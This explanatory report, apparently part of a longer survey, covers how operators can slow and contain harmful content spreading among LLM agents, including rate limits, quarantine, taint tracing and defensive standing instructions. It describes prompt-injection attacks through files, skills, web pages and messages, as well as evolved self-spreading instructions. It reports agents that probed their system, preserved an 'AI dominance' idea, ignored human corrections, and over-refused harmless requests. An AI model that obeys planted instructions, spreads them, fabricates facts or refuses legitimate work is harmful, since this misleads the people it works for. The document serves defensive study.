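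Twycross and Williamson's throttle has a more serious weakness for agent networks, because it does not limit repeated contacts. Ganesh and colleagues excluded worms that find their targets in a machine's own address lists, since these worms are hard to distinguish from normal use. Harmful content often spreads between agents through such existing contacts. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* passed it on in documents their users were already exchanging, so a limit on new contacts would have missed much of the spread. Operators should therefore also count how many different agents read each agent's output, including its regular readers.

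Williamson later considered messaging networks, where a worm can spread through users' contact lists. The throttle limits users with long lists the most, which makes the network sparser in practice. Williamson expected the throttle only to slow a virus until a more definite defense, such as a detection signature, was ready.

### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has tried forwarding caps on a much larger scale. After a six-month test that began in 2018, WhatsApp (2018) limited all users to forwarding a message to five chats at once. The company reported that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%. In April 2020, it limited users to one chat at a time when forwarding messages that had already been forwarded at least five times. The number of these highly forwarded messages then fell by 70%, according to a spokesperson quoted by 9to5Google (2020).

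These changes are large, but the figures come from the company and count only forwards. They don't measure how many people saw or believed a false story. They also come from before-and-after comparisons during a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people's reasons for sharing were changing quickly. The 70% figure covers only messages that WhatsApp recognized as highly forwarded, and users could avoid that label. NDTV noted that they could copy the text and paste it into as many chats as they liked. Fact-checkers in Brazil told Poynter (2018) that people were saving images and videos to their phones and sending them as new messages.

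The limit therefore works partly by adding a small effort that discourages people from sharing without preventing it. This is likely to slow agents less. Someone forwarding a joke may give up after five chats, but an agent following an instruction can easily repeat the same step hundreds of times. Limits for agents should therefore count the total over time, not the number of recipients per action, and should include copied text as well as forwarded messages.

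In a simulation, WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit delayed the spread of content considerably but did not block highly viral content. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, collected messages from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections. They tracked 784,000 different images and used the data to model how content moves between groups.

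This result is partly due to the type of model they used. In a susceptible-exposed-infected model, people who start sharing never stop, so a limit that leaves any route open can only delay the spread, as in the bottom half of the table above. Real content often goes out of date. Melo and colleagues found that 80% of images that appeared in at least two groups circulated for no more than two days, although a few were still appearing after two months.

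Slowing the spread of harmful content can prevent most of the harm when the content is short-lived. If the number of people who have seen an image doubles every six hours, it grows 256-fold in two days. If it doubles every 12 hours, it grows only 16-fold. An operator can get the same benefit for shared files and memory entries by making them expire. Harmful content in a permanent archive can still spread eventually, however much the operator slows it.

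### Removing reshared posts on Facebook

Feed ranking can reduce exposure without stopping anyone from posting. In the most direct test of this, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook users to feeds without reshared posts for three months around the 2020 US election (*Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*). Reshares make up about a quarter of the posts people see on Facebook, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank.

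These users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked on less partisan news. But Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on their political beliefs or opinions. The users did know less about the news, because the change had removed useful posts as well as misleading ones.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is much stronger evidence about individual exposure than WhatsApp's figures. But the experiment changed only the participants' own feeds, so it is weaker evidence about spread through a network. People who would have seen a story through a participant could still get it from someone else. Removing reshares for everyone might have a larger effect, since preventing one reshare also prevents the later ones it would have led to.

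The null result suggests that reducing exposure may not reduce harm. Cutting contacts reduces new cases only if those contacts would have changed someone's behavior. Adults in an election year have had many other influences on their opinions, and three months with fewer reshares is a small change by comparison. Agents can be far easier to influence. In Vaid's experiments, seeing a single accepted cheat made most agents cheat. An operator testing a lower-ranked feed should therefore measure how many agents adopt a behavior as well as how many read about it.

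How much a lower rank helps depends on how far down the list agents read. If agents read only the top ten entries, moving a suspect entry to fiftieth place removes it from nearly every ordinary search, but the move does almost nothing if they read the whole feed. Ranking by test results can make matters worse, because an entry that succeeded by cheating may rank at the top.

### Setting a limit from normal traffic

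A good limit is just above what healthy agents need. In *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment*, Sekar, Xie and colleagues based their limits on a week of traffic on 1,133 machines in a university department. They counted how many different destinations each machine contacted in time windows of 10 to 500 seconds. For their containment test, they set the limit for each window length at the 99.5th percentile, the number that machines exceeded in only 0.5% of windows.

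They used several windows because normal traffic comes in bursts. A machine may contact many others in a few seconds but rarely keeps that up for long. A limit over a single short window therefore has to allow a rate that would be very high if sustained all day. Suppose an agent's 99.5th percentile is three readers in a minute, 12 in an hour and 30 in a day. A limit of three per minute alone would let an affected agent reach 4,320 readers in a day. Adding the hourly and daily limits reduces that to 30 without blocking ordinary bursts.

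Using several windows also reduced false alarms in Sekar and colleagues' tests. On one test day, a single 20-second window set to catch the same slow worms raised an average of 3.4 alarms every ten seconds, while the combined windows raised 0.04. The researchers then simulated a worm making one attempt every two seconds among 100,000 machines, 5% of them vulnerable. The defense limited each suspect machine from when it was flagged until someone quarantined it, between one and about eight minutes later. The table shows how far the worm had spread after 1,000 seconds.

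| Defense | Vulnerable machines infected |
|---|---|
| Quarantine only | about 60% |
| Quarantine and a limit over one window | about 30% |
| Quarantine and limits over several windows | 10% |

An operator of agents can follow the same steps, starting by counting the different readers of each agent's output over a minute, an hour and a day, using logs from a period with no known outbreak. Coordinators and workers need separate limits, because a limit that suits workers may stop a coordinator from doing its job. Ganesh and colleagues report the same problem with rate limits on busy servers. The operator then compares the daily figure with 1/(carrying share × adoption probability), adjusted for how many days an agent can go between checks. If normal use is higher than this, the throttle can only slow the spread, and some other measure has to bring R below 1.

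An hourly limit at the 99.5th percentile would still catch about five of 1,000 healthy agents in a typical hour. Delaying their extra messages does less damage than blocking them, which is why Twycross and Williamson's throttle uses a queue. The queue also helps identify harmful agents, because a brief burst of legitimate work soon clears, while an agent trying to reach everyone keeps adding to its queue.

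The effectiveness of a rate limit can depend as much on which contacts it counts as on how many it allows. Wong, Bielski and Studer (2005) compared several rate-limiting schemes on traffic from a large network, including real attacks. Schemes based on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, made substantially fewer errors than those based on other traffic statistics. A worm that guesses numerical addresses skips the DNS lookup that usually comes first when a person visits a site. Agent operators could try a similar rule that allows the contacts a task assignment calls for and limits others more tightly.

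### When many agents share the load

Limiting each agent separately can fail to stop spread that is divided among many agents. If every agent can reach ten new readers an hour, 1,000 agents can reach 10,000 an hour without any of them breaking the limit. Agents that can start other agents make this worse. An agent that starts five helpers, each with its own allowance, raises its combined limit from ten readers an hour to 60.

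A total cap that keeps R below 1 still ensures that each chain eventually dies out, but the number of cases depends on how many agents start out affected. At R = 0.75, for example, 100 starting agents lead to an average of 400 cases. An attacker who controls many agents, or a faulty update that reaches many at once, can therefore do a lot of harm even when R is below 1.

Ganesh and colleagues showed how pooling evidence can help. They simulated a worm on a corporate network where a quarter of its attempts found a vulnerable machine. Each machine had a detector that watched for failed connections and was set to raise about one false alarm a year. Faster worms were easier to detect, and one making ten attempts per second never got beyond the first machine. When the worm made only one attempt every 100 seconds, the detectors had ended just 40% of outbreaks after 30 minutes, and an average of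 about 34 machines were infected in the rest.

The researchers then let the machines share their evidence. When several machines looked slightly suspicious, the system raised its estimate of how many were infected and lowered the amount of evidence it needed to quarantine any one machine. The slow worm still spread further than the fast ones, but it infected fewer machines than before. In every run, the system had quarantined all infected machines by the 30-minute mark.

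The simplest form of pooling for agents is a single limit on contacts, shared by all agents working on one task, including any helpers they start. A second count should total the readers of each text and its close copies, whoever sent them. This count matters most for shared files, because an agent that writes one file makes only one entry in the log of outgoing messages, even if 500 other agents read it.

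### Limits on language-model agents

Experiments on language-model agents have tested the number of links more than the speed of contact. Niu and colleagues came closest to testing sparse links. In their small groups, the first agent affected fewer others when it had fewer links. Zhang and colleagues assumed a contact rate in their model and did not test it. Neither study limited how fast working agents could send messages.

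Agents may also respond to a limit in ways that worms did not. An agent with a cap on messages might put more into each one, which could raise the share of messages that carry harmful content. It might also leave text in a shared file rather than send it. A test of a rate limit should therefore record how much text agents exchange and every channel they use, and check whether the number of affected agents falls along with the number of messages.

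Who can impose a limit depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems run by one organization, systems that several organizations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single operator can limit every agent. In a shared system, an organization that limits its own agents slows its own work while much of the benefit goes to the others, so the limit is best placed in the shared channel and written into the rules. In an open environment, an organization can't slow down other people's agents, but it can limit how much outside content its own agents read each hour.

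## Holding back and removing harmful content

A throttle slows harmless messages as much as harmful ones. Quarantine is more selective, because it holds back suspect content and lets the rest through. It also has to deal with content that agents have already read and copied, so a full quarantine has six steps:

1. Flag a suspect item, based on a filter, an agent's report or a person's complaint.
2. Hold it before delivery. If it is already in a shared folder, stop new readers from opening it.
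3. Trace its copies and descendants, meaning any later files, messages and memories that drew on it.
4. Remove the harmful ones or replace them with clean versions.
5. Clean the memories of agents that absorbed the content.
6. Release whatever turned out to be harmless.

The hold matters most when agents read new files quickly. In the 30-agent runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a harmful file took a median of three time steps after it was written to affect a reader. A check that finished four steps after delivery would have come too late for at least half of the transmissions.

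Most of the items a filter holds for review may be harmless. Suppose 1% of 1,000 daily items are harmful, and a filter flags 90% of the harmful items and 5% of the harmless ones. It holds about 59 items a day, of which about 50 are harmless. Reviewing all 59 at ten minutes each takes nearly ten hours.

Approval should apply to one version of a file, so that any later edit triggers a new check. Reid and colleagues mention a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that let people edit existing posts without proving who they were. Someone could have changed a post after a reader vetted it.

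### Files that outlast a reset

Resetting an affected agent clears its memory but leaves the files it wrote. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an agent wrote a file at step 5 that directly affected 14 other agents over the next 41 steps. The content then spread from them to eight more, so the file led to 22 of the run's 30 cases. If an operator had reset those 14 agents but kept the file, the agents could have picked up the content again by reopening it.

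Removing the file at step 5 would probably have prevented fewer than 22 cases. The run began with three planted documents, and some of the same agents would have come across the content elsewhere.

An outbreak can resume after a long gap without new cases. In a GPT-OSS-120B run, the spread from one planted document stopped for 23 steps and then reached five more agents. In another run, the first agent to read a planted document did not adopt the belief, but three later readers did. Those three and the agents downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 cases. An agent that rejects a harmful file should also report it, because its refusal doesn't protect the next reader.

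If an operator cleans only the files or only the agents' memories, the harmful content can return from whichever was left. Suppose an operator removes every harmful file but misses one affected agent, which then writes five new files. At the study's average rate of 69% per file, the chance that at least one carries the belief is over 99%, treating the files as independent. It is safer to first block the files known to carry the content and hold all new output from affected agents, then clean the agents' memories, and lift the hold last.

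### Tracing copies and descendants

Reid and colleagues recommend finding descendants with taint tracing, an established security technique. The system tags each piece of incoming data with its origin, and everything made from that data inherits the tag. If one agent summarizes a tagged web page and a second agent uses the summary in a plan, both the summary and the plan carry the page's tag. If the page later turns out to be harmful, the operator can find both by searching for the tag, even if neither repeats a sentence from the page. The file store and the message service should attach the tags, because an agent may drop a tag when it rewrites a text.

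Exact matching misses many of these descendants. A digital fingerprint of a whole file changes when anyone edits a single character. Searching for a distinctive phrase works better, but fails once an agent rewords it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, affected agents repeated the instruction to spread the content in 68% of their new files but copied it word for word in only 55%, so an exact search would have missed about one in five copies.

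The misses also build up. Once an agent has reworded the content, copies of the new wording don't match the original either, so the quarantine doesn't stop them from spreading. In the study's test without an outside server to restore the text, the planted belief appeared word for word in 80% of the files that carried the content at the first hop, 64% at the second and 60% at the third, though the last two figures come from only 14 and five files. Reid and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may actively change harmful instructions as it passes them on, much as some computer viruses change their own code.

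Tags have the opposite weakness of marking too much. Suppose an agent reads one harmful file and then writes ten files. If each of those has three new readers, and each reader writes ten more files, 310 files will have the tag, and many of them may contain nothing harmful. A tag shows only that harmful content could have reached a file. Like read logs, tags are best used to narrow the search before the operator compares the meaning of the remaining files with the original harmful file.

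A record of where a file came from can help even when the file is empty. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

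Scanning the file's contents would not have caught the mistake, but a tag showing that an agent had created the file without any source could have. One of the agents also tried to rebuild the missing list, which is a reason to replace some files instead of silently deleting them. A short correction under the same file name could discourage rebuilding. But the agents had already ignored repeated corrections from people, so the operator would probably have to correct their memories as well.

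### Checking the most-read files first

Few operators can check every file closely. If a file has a probability *q* of carrying harmful content, *n* unaffected agents have yet to read it, and each would adopt the behavior with probability *a*, then leaving it in place leads directly to an average of

q × n × a

new cases. A check that catches a fraction *d* of harmful files prevents *d* times that number. If files differ only in how many agents will read them, the operator prevents the most cases by checking the most-read files first.

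For example, suppose a team has 200 shared files. Ten of them will each get 40 more readings, and the other 190 will each get two more. Checking those ten files covers 400 of the 780 future readings, or 51%, whereas checking ten files at random covers about 5% on average.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends this approach but does not test it. In its large runs, the biggest spreaders affected most of their readers through a single file. The benefit would be smaller where spread is more even, as among the GPT-5.6 Luna agents.

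The number of past readers is only a rough guide to *n*. A file that every agent has already read can't affect any more agents, unless some have been reset since. A reference document that gains one new reader a day for 40 days can do more damage than a report that 20 agents read today and none open again. *q* also varies between files, so files from outside the organization and files that share a tag with a known carrier deserve a higher place in the queue than their readership alone would give them.

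### How fast and how widely a block must work

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues compared two ways of containing a computer worm. Address blocking ignores all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering drops any traffic that matches a signature of the worm, whichever machine sent it. The researchers simulated the Code Red worm among 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected machine trying ten random internet addresses per second. They counted a defense as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, with 95% certainty.

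If every machine applied the defense, address blocking had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering could begin as late as two hours after the outbreak started.

The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's speed. There are 2³² possible addresses, so an infected machine finds a vulnerable one at a rate of

10 × 360,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.00084 per second

or about one every 20 minutes. If defenders block each machine 20 minutes after its infection, it has infected one other on average, and R is 1. Any longer delay allows the worm to keep spreading. Content filtering works differently because one signature stops every infected machine at once. Two hours of unchecked growth from a single machine produces an average of about 420 infections, or 0.1% of the vulnerable machines.

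The same reasoning applies to agents. In the earlier throttling example, with 0.4 transmissions and 0.1 recoveries per affected agent per hour, one affected agent becomes e^(0.3t) after *t* hours:

| Hours before the block starts | Affected agents |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 37 |
| 24 | 1,340 |

Blocking every copy stops the spread no matter when the block begins, but starting at hour 24 instead of hour 12 leaves 36 times as many agents to clean. Isolating agents one at a time would bring R below 1 only if the operator isolated each agent within about 2.9 hours after it was affected.

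These are averages, and an outbreak that happens to spread quickly at the start can grow much larger. After four hours without any defense, Moore and colleagues' simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but at least 80% in the worst 5% of runs. They therefore judged defenses by the 95th percentile of infections, which is also a sensible standard for an agent network.

Moore and colleagues note that content filtering would do no better than address blocking if every copy of the worm were different, because each infected machine would need its own signature. Agents that paraphrase can create the same problem. A filter that matches phrases needs a new signature for each version, and each version spreads freely until the operator finds it. A filter that recognizes meaning may cover many wordings at once.

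Faster worms leave too little time for people to respond. When the simulated worm tried 100 addresses per second, content filtering had to begin within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10%, and address blocking within three minutes. At 1,000 per second, even content filtering had to begin within about two minutes. Agents in a busy chat can also pass on content within minutes, so the hold should start automatically and a person should review it afterwards.

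The filters' location also mattered. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at 75% of customer networks still let Code Red infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because much of the traffic between other networks passes through those providers. A filter for agents, like a throttle, therefore works best on a shared channel.

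Even a fast response can fail if it leaves small gaps. Against a worm trying 100 addresses per second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, even though those providers covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Similarly, a block at an agent team's file store won't stop copies that travel by email or sit in private folders.

### The delay in Community Notes

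Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, provides evidence from real users on how much a delay matters. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note under the post once raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. The post stays up, so a note is a weaker measure than removal.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated that a note reduced a post's later reposts by 46.1%, but its total reposts by only 11.6%, because most reposts came before the note. If the effect is about the same for early and late reposts, only about a quarter (11.6/46.1) of the reposts a post would otherwise have received were still to come when its note appeared, so deleting the post at that moment would have prevented at most that share.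 Notes that appeared within 1 to 12 hours reduced total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took 47 hours or more reduced them by 0.1%. An early label can therefore prevent about as much resharing as a later deletion.

Many notes arrive late or not at all. ISD, a think tank that studies online disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. In a sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

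This may explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2024) found no evidence that introducing the system significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts. Notes can work well on the posts that get them early but still have little effect on total engagement.

Writing notes faster has not eliminated the delay in rating them. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) examined seven months in which AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. Raters approved 89% of the AI notes that reached a verdict, compared with 68% of human ones. But the median wait for a verdict was about six hours for both, and most notes never received enough ratings to get one. An operator who adds more detectors without adding reviewers will probably face a similar backlog.

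A shortage of raters on X lets false claims spread, because posts stay visible while they wait. In a quarantine, which withholds items until someone checks them, a shortage of reviewers delays honest work instead. One compromise is to release items with few expected readers after a time limit and keep holding those likely to be widely read until someone has checked them.

Labels can also lead authors to remove their own posts. According to the University of Rochester, authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes remained private. Deleting a post prevents it from being reshared, but copies and screenshots remain. An operator can similarly ask an agent's owner to withdraw a file, but still has to trace its copies.

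### Newcomers and those already inside

Holding or removing content mainly protects agents that have not yet read it. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on newcomers separately from the effect on existing members in two large forums: r/TheRedPill, known for misogyny, and r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump and was known for racist posts. Reddit quarantined the first in 2018 and the second in 2019. It removed them from search results and recommendations and showed visitors a warning page, but members could still read and post.

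The researchers compared the six months before and after each quarantine, and checked the changes against 100 similar forums in each case.

| Measure | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| New users | −79.5% | −58% |
| Total posts | −52% | no clear change |
| Rate of misogynistic or racist words | no clear change | no clear change |

The quarantine was effective at keeping newcomers out, and there was no sign that the warning attracted curious visitors. Users who stayed used hateful language as often as before, even though Reddit had told r/TheRedPill's moderators that the forum could leave quarantine only if its misogyny declined. Total misogyny in that forum probably still fell by about half, because there were half as many posts.

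Both forums were unusual cases that Reddit had chosen. Chandrasekharan and colleagues counted only people who posted, so the fall in new readers could have been larger or smaller. They also did not measure whether people went to other sites instead.

A quarantine that cut transmission between agents by 58% would stop the spread only where R was below 2.4, and one that cut it by 79.5% only where R was below 4.9. Agents already affected would still need separate treatment, since those in *Share-Borne AI Virus* did not lose the planted content on their own.

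An operator can edit what its agents remember, which Reddit can't do with its users. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that the operator can return an agent to a known good state. The right checkpoint is one from before the agent first encountered the content, and the operator can find that time from the read log or the tags. Restoring it also erases the agent's memory of any useful work done since. Deleting individual memory entries preserves more, but the operator has to find all the affected ones.

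*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a ready-made classifier that could help find planted content in memory lists. It flagged all 104 lists that contained the planted content and none of 104 ordinary ones. It also flagged all 24 lists to which the researchers had added legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm totals before ordering. When the researchers instead asked it whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only four of the 24 and still caught all the lists with the planted content.

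The classifier was much worse at finding false beliefs when no instruction came with them, missing four of the five lists that contained only the planted belief. Cleaning with such a tool could therefore remove the instruction that makes the content spread but leave agents acting on the belief. To find the remaining false entries, the operator can look up what each agent saved after reading a known carrier and compare it with a trusted source.

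Searching only the newest entries would also miss some cases. The study's main labels counted a memory as affected only if the agent had written the content during the current interaction. Of 54 memories labeled clean, 14 still contained all the planted content from earlier sessions. The operator should search the whole memory and any backups or copies of the agent made after its first exposure. A cleaned agent remains susceptible, so the operator should keep blocking known carriers and their reworded versions after the agent returns to work.

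## Making each agent refuse or filter what it receives

A quarantine works only if someone recognizes harmful content before many agents have read it. Agent-level filters deal with content that gets past the quarantine, and they can take five forms. The operator can add a warning to an agent's standing instructions, the text it reads at the start of every session. A separate program can screen messages and files before the agent reads them, control what it saves to memory, or check what it sends to others. The developer can also train the model to resist harmful content. None of these requires knowing the whole contact graph, as some guards do.

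### Ideas selected to spread

The most encouraging evidence on standing instructions comes from *Mind Viruses*. Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked how ideas spread through the six-agent coding team described earlier, whose agents shared a workspace and a task queue and could message one another. The agent that started each outbreak could only send messages, and its instructions contained the idea and a drive to spread it. The researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite those instructions for about nine generations, and kept the versions that spread best. This selection makes the experiment a harder test than most content that agents come across by accident would be.

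The two harmful ideas, one country's dominance and AI's dominance over humans, spread less widely than the harmless ones. Agents that adopted a harmful idea rarely took the worst actions. Gemini 3 Flash agents converted to AI dominance often created files to preserve the idea, but they went on to probe the surrounding computer system in only one of 20 trials.

The idea spread much less when the first agent could message only one teammate, which could then message the other four. It usually failed at the second hop, from that teammate to the others. But the researchers had selected versions of the idea in teams where the first agent could message everyone directly, so the selection had not favored versions that a second agent would pass on.

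Their other experiment did favor such versions. Two agents talked for ten turns each and then kept only what they had saved to files. Those that had taken up the content then met unaffected agents, and so on down a chain. The researchers selected content that survived two hops and ended up with four sets of instructions for actions ranging from a nuisance to serious damage. After a small drop at the second hop, all four spread at a nearly constant rate. Weak spread across two hops therefore doesn't protect against content that someone has tuned to survive them.

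Affected agents passed the content on in about half of their meetings. At that rate, an outbreak grows if each affected agent meets more than about two new agents before someone cleans it.

A model that resisted one kind of content could still be susceptible to another. GPT-5.4 rejected AI dominance in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as susceptible to the action instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both, and even when the researchers put the content in its own standing instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent.

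### A one-paragraph warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues then added a paragraph to the standing instructions of the unaffected agents. It described self-spreading ideas and told agents to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. Although nobody had tuned the wording, none of the four sets of instructions spread with the warning in place. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the affected one to remove the content from its own instructions.

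The researchers next tried to evolve content that could get past the warning, using agents that ran Claude Haiku 4.5. The rewriting model could read full transcripts of its failed attempts. After 15 generations and more than 150 versions, none had spread beyond the first hop. Only one version reached the first hop with any regularity, about 5% of the time.

The researchers think the warning worked so well because their content spread only if it openly told agents to pass it on. A rule against that kind of request could catch every version. Such a rule would probably do little against the cheats in Vaid's experiments or a false claim in a report, which can spread without any such request.

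Papadopoulos and colleagues list several other limits. The agents started with little context and often had nothing to do, which made them more likely to engage with whoever contacted them. They could also edit their own standing instructions, which real agents can't always do. All the content came from automated rewriting, which tends to produce overt instructions to spread. Most of the tests used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers didn't test long contexts, and they can't rule out an attack that persuades a model to ignore its standing instructions altogether.

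The experiments measured spread but did not measure disruption to normal work. For example, a coordinator might ask workers to apply a security update and tell their helpers to do the same, which is the kind of request that the warning forbids.

### Rules from the OpenClaw community

Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results from written rules in *AgentWorm*. They took three sets of rules from advice that operators of OpenClaw agents share online. The first set was a general instruction to be cautious. The second added a rule to treat text from web pages, emails and other users as data, never as instructions. The third added a ban on agents changing their own settings files in response to something they had read.

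The harmful content arrived through a web page, a direct message or a skill (an add-on package that equips an agent for a new task). The table shows how often the whole attack succeeded, averaged over four models.

| Route | No rules | General caution | Plus data rule | Plus settings rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
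| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

With rules in place, the figure for each route comes from 60 trials, so a difference of ten points, such as the apparent rise for skills under the data rule, may be due to chance. The overall fall to 37% is too large to be chance, but it isn't enough to stop an outbreak at the researchers' assumed rate of five contacts per cycle. Each affected agent would still affect 1.85 others, compared with 3.25 without any rules.

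Zhang and colleagues examined 393 community templates for agents' standing instructions and found that fewer than half contained any security language. At most a handful protected the agent's settings files.

### Why the two studies disagree

The rules covered different things. All the content in *Mind Viruses* shared only one feature, a request to pass something on, and none of the AgentWorm rules required agents to refuse such requests.

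The harmful text also ended up in different places. In *Mind Viruses*, it arrived in a message from another agent and the warning was in the standing instructions, so the agent had to weigh an outsider's request against a trusted rule. In *AgentWorm*, installing a skill could write the harmful text into the same file as the rules. Zhang and colleagues found that agents most often failed by giving the harmful text and the rules equal authority and following whichever had more concrete steps.

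That can't be the whole explanation, because 35% of attacks by direct message succeeded against the strictest rules. The models also differed. Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, while the attempt to evolve content against the warning used only Claude Haiku 4.5. AgentWorm's content read like routine setup work, and the attacking agent could try three times.

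Testing the *Mind Viruses* warning on AgentWorm's routes and models would show how much each difference matters. So far, near-total immunity has been shown only against messages that openly ask an agent to spread something, and an operator shouldn't expect the same from a general rule to be careful.

This difference greatly changes how many agents need protection. If R is 2 and a warning blocks every attack, giving it to just over half of the agents brings R below 1. The strictest AgentWorm rules cut attack success by 43%, so R would still be about 1.1 even if every agent had them.

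### Vaccines and the cost of suspicion

Written rules can also make agents refuse things they should do. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both this drawback and the rules' benefit in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction that would destroy equipment if the team carried it out.

The researchers compared written safety instructions with what they call vaccines, which are false memories of having safely handled a malicious message on a topic unrelated to the attack. Both defenses had a passive version, in which the agent only had to be wary or refuse, and an active version, in which it also warned the other agents. The researchers ran 180 simulations of each defense across five OpenAI models. In a separate test, they gave agents harmless but unusual instructions and counted how often the agents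 complied.

| Defense | Harmful outcome avoided | Harmless unusual instruction followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine cut harmful outcomes from 23% to 10% without measurably reducing cooperation. The written instructions protected about as well, given the margins of error, but agents given them refused 39–48% of the harmless requests. One plausible reason is that an example shows an agent what a malicious message looks like, while an instruction to be alert leaves the agent to guess which messages are malicious.

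The results behind these averages vary widely between models. With the passive vaccine, GPT-4o mini still caused the harmful outcome in half of its simulations, the same as with no defense, whereas the active vaccine reduced this to 14%. With written instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo avoided the harmful outcome only 67–72% of the time, down from 86% without them. The instructions made one version of GPT-4o perfectly safe in these tests, but they also cut the share of harmless requests it followed from 92% to at most 26%.

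These models are old, so no one should rely on the numbers today. Compliance with odd requests is also only a rough measure of teamwork, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge. The method is still worth copying. Anyone who adopts the *Mind Viruses* warning should test it on legitimate requests to pass something on, because it is most likely to block those.

### Similar measures for people

Psychologists have tried related measures on people. Inoculation exposes them to a weakened example of a manipulation technique, much as the vaccines do with agents. An accuracy prompt gets people to consider whether a headline is true before they share it.

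The effects on people are small compared with the best results for agents. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran short inoculation videos as YouTube advertisements and found that viewers became about 5% better at recognizing manipulation. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* and found that the prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10%. If actual sharing fell by the same amount, an R of 1.5 would drop only to 1.35.

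Inoculation can also wear off. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues had people play a game that taught them common misinformation techniques. The effect lasted at least three months in players who were tested regularly, but was no longer significant after two months in those who weren't.

An agent's warning doesn't fade in this way, because the agent rereads it at the start of every session. It could still lose influence during a very long session, and it can disappear if the agent is able to edit its own instructions.

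### Screening incoming messages

A separate filter can screen messages without making the agent itself more suspicious. The main difficulty is that harmful messages are usually rare. Suppose agents exchange 10,000 messages a day, 10 of them harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- harmful messages flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- harmless messages flagged: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

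Fewer than one alarm in 11 is real, even though the filter sounds very accurate. If it blocks everything it flags, agents lose about 100 harmless messages a day and still receive one harmful message every two days. Catching all 10 harmful messages would hardly change the proportion of real alarms. The false positive rate has to fall to about 0.1% before half of the alarms are real.

A second check on the flagged messages can help a lot. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves about nine harmful messages and one harmless one flagged. Two checks that rely on the same model will probably share many mistakes, so the improvement may be much smaller.

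The balance also changes during an outbreak. If 500 of the 10,000 messages are harmful, the same filter flags 475 of them and only 95 harmless ones. So a filter that is too noisy for blocking messages on an ordinary day may be good enough once an operator knows that something is spreading.

A filter that blocks known attacks can still miss adapted versions of them. Zhang and colleagues also tested Hermes Agent, a platform with a scanner that checks skills against more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked all of their original harmful skills. After they adapted the skills, it flagged none, and 57% of the attacks succeeded. The equivalent rate on OpenClaw, which has no such scanner, was 91%, but some of the difference came from other features of Hermes, such as loading a skill in full only when the agent needs it.

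Labeling the source of a message is less restrictive than blocking it. In *Mind Viruses*, spread fell substantially when agents believed they were talking to strangers on a social network instead of working on an open-ended task. On a simulated network with public posts, the researchers' method produced no content that spread by persuasion alone. Agents were more distrustful there, and unrelated posts diluted the message.

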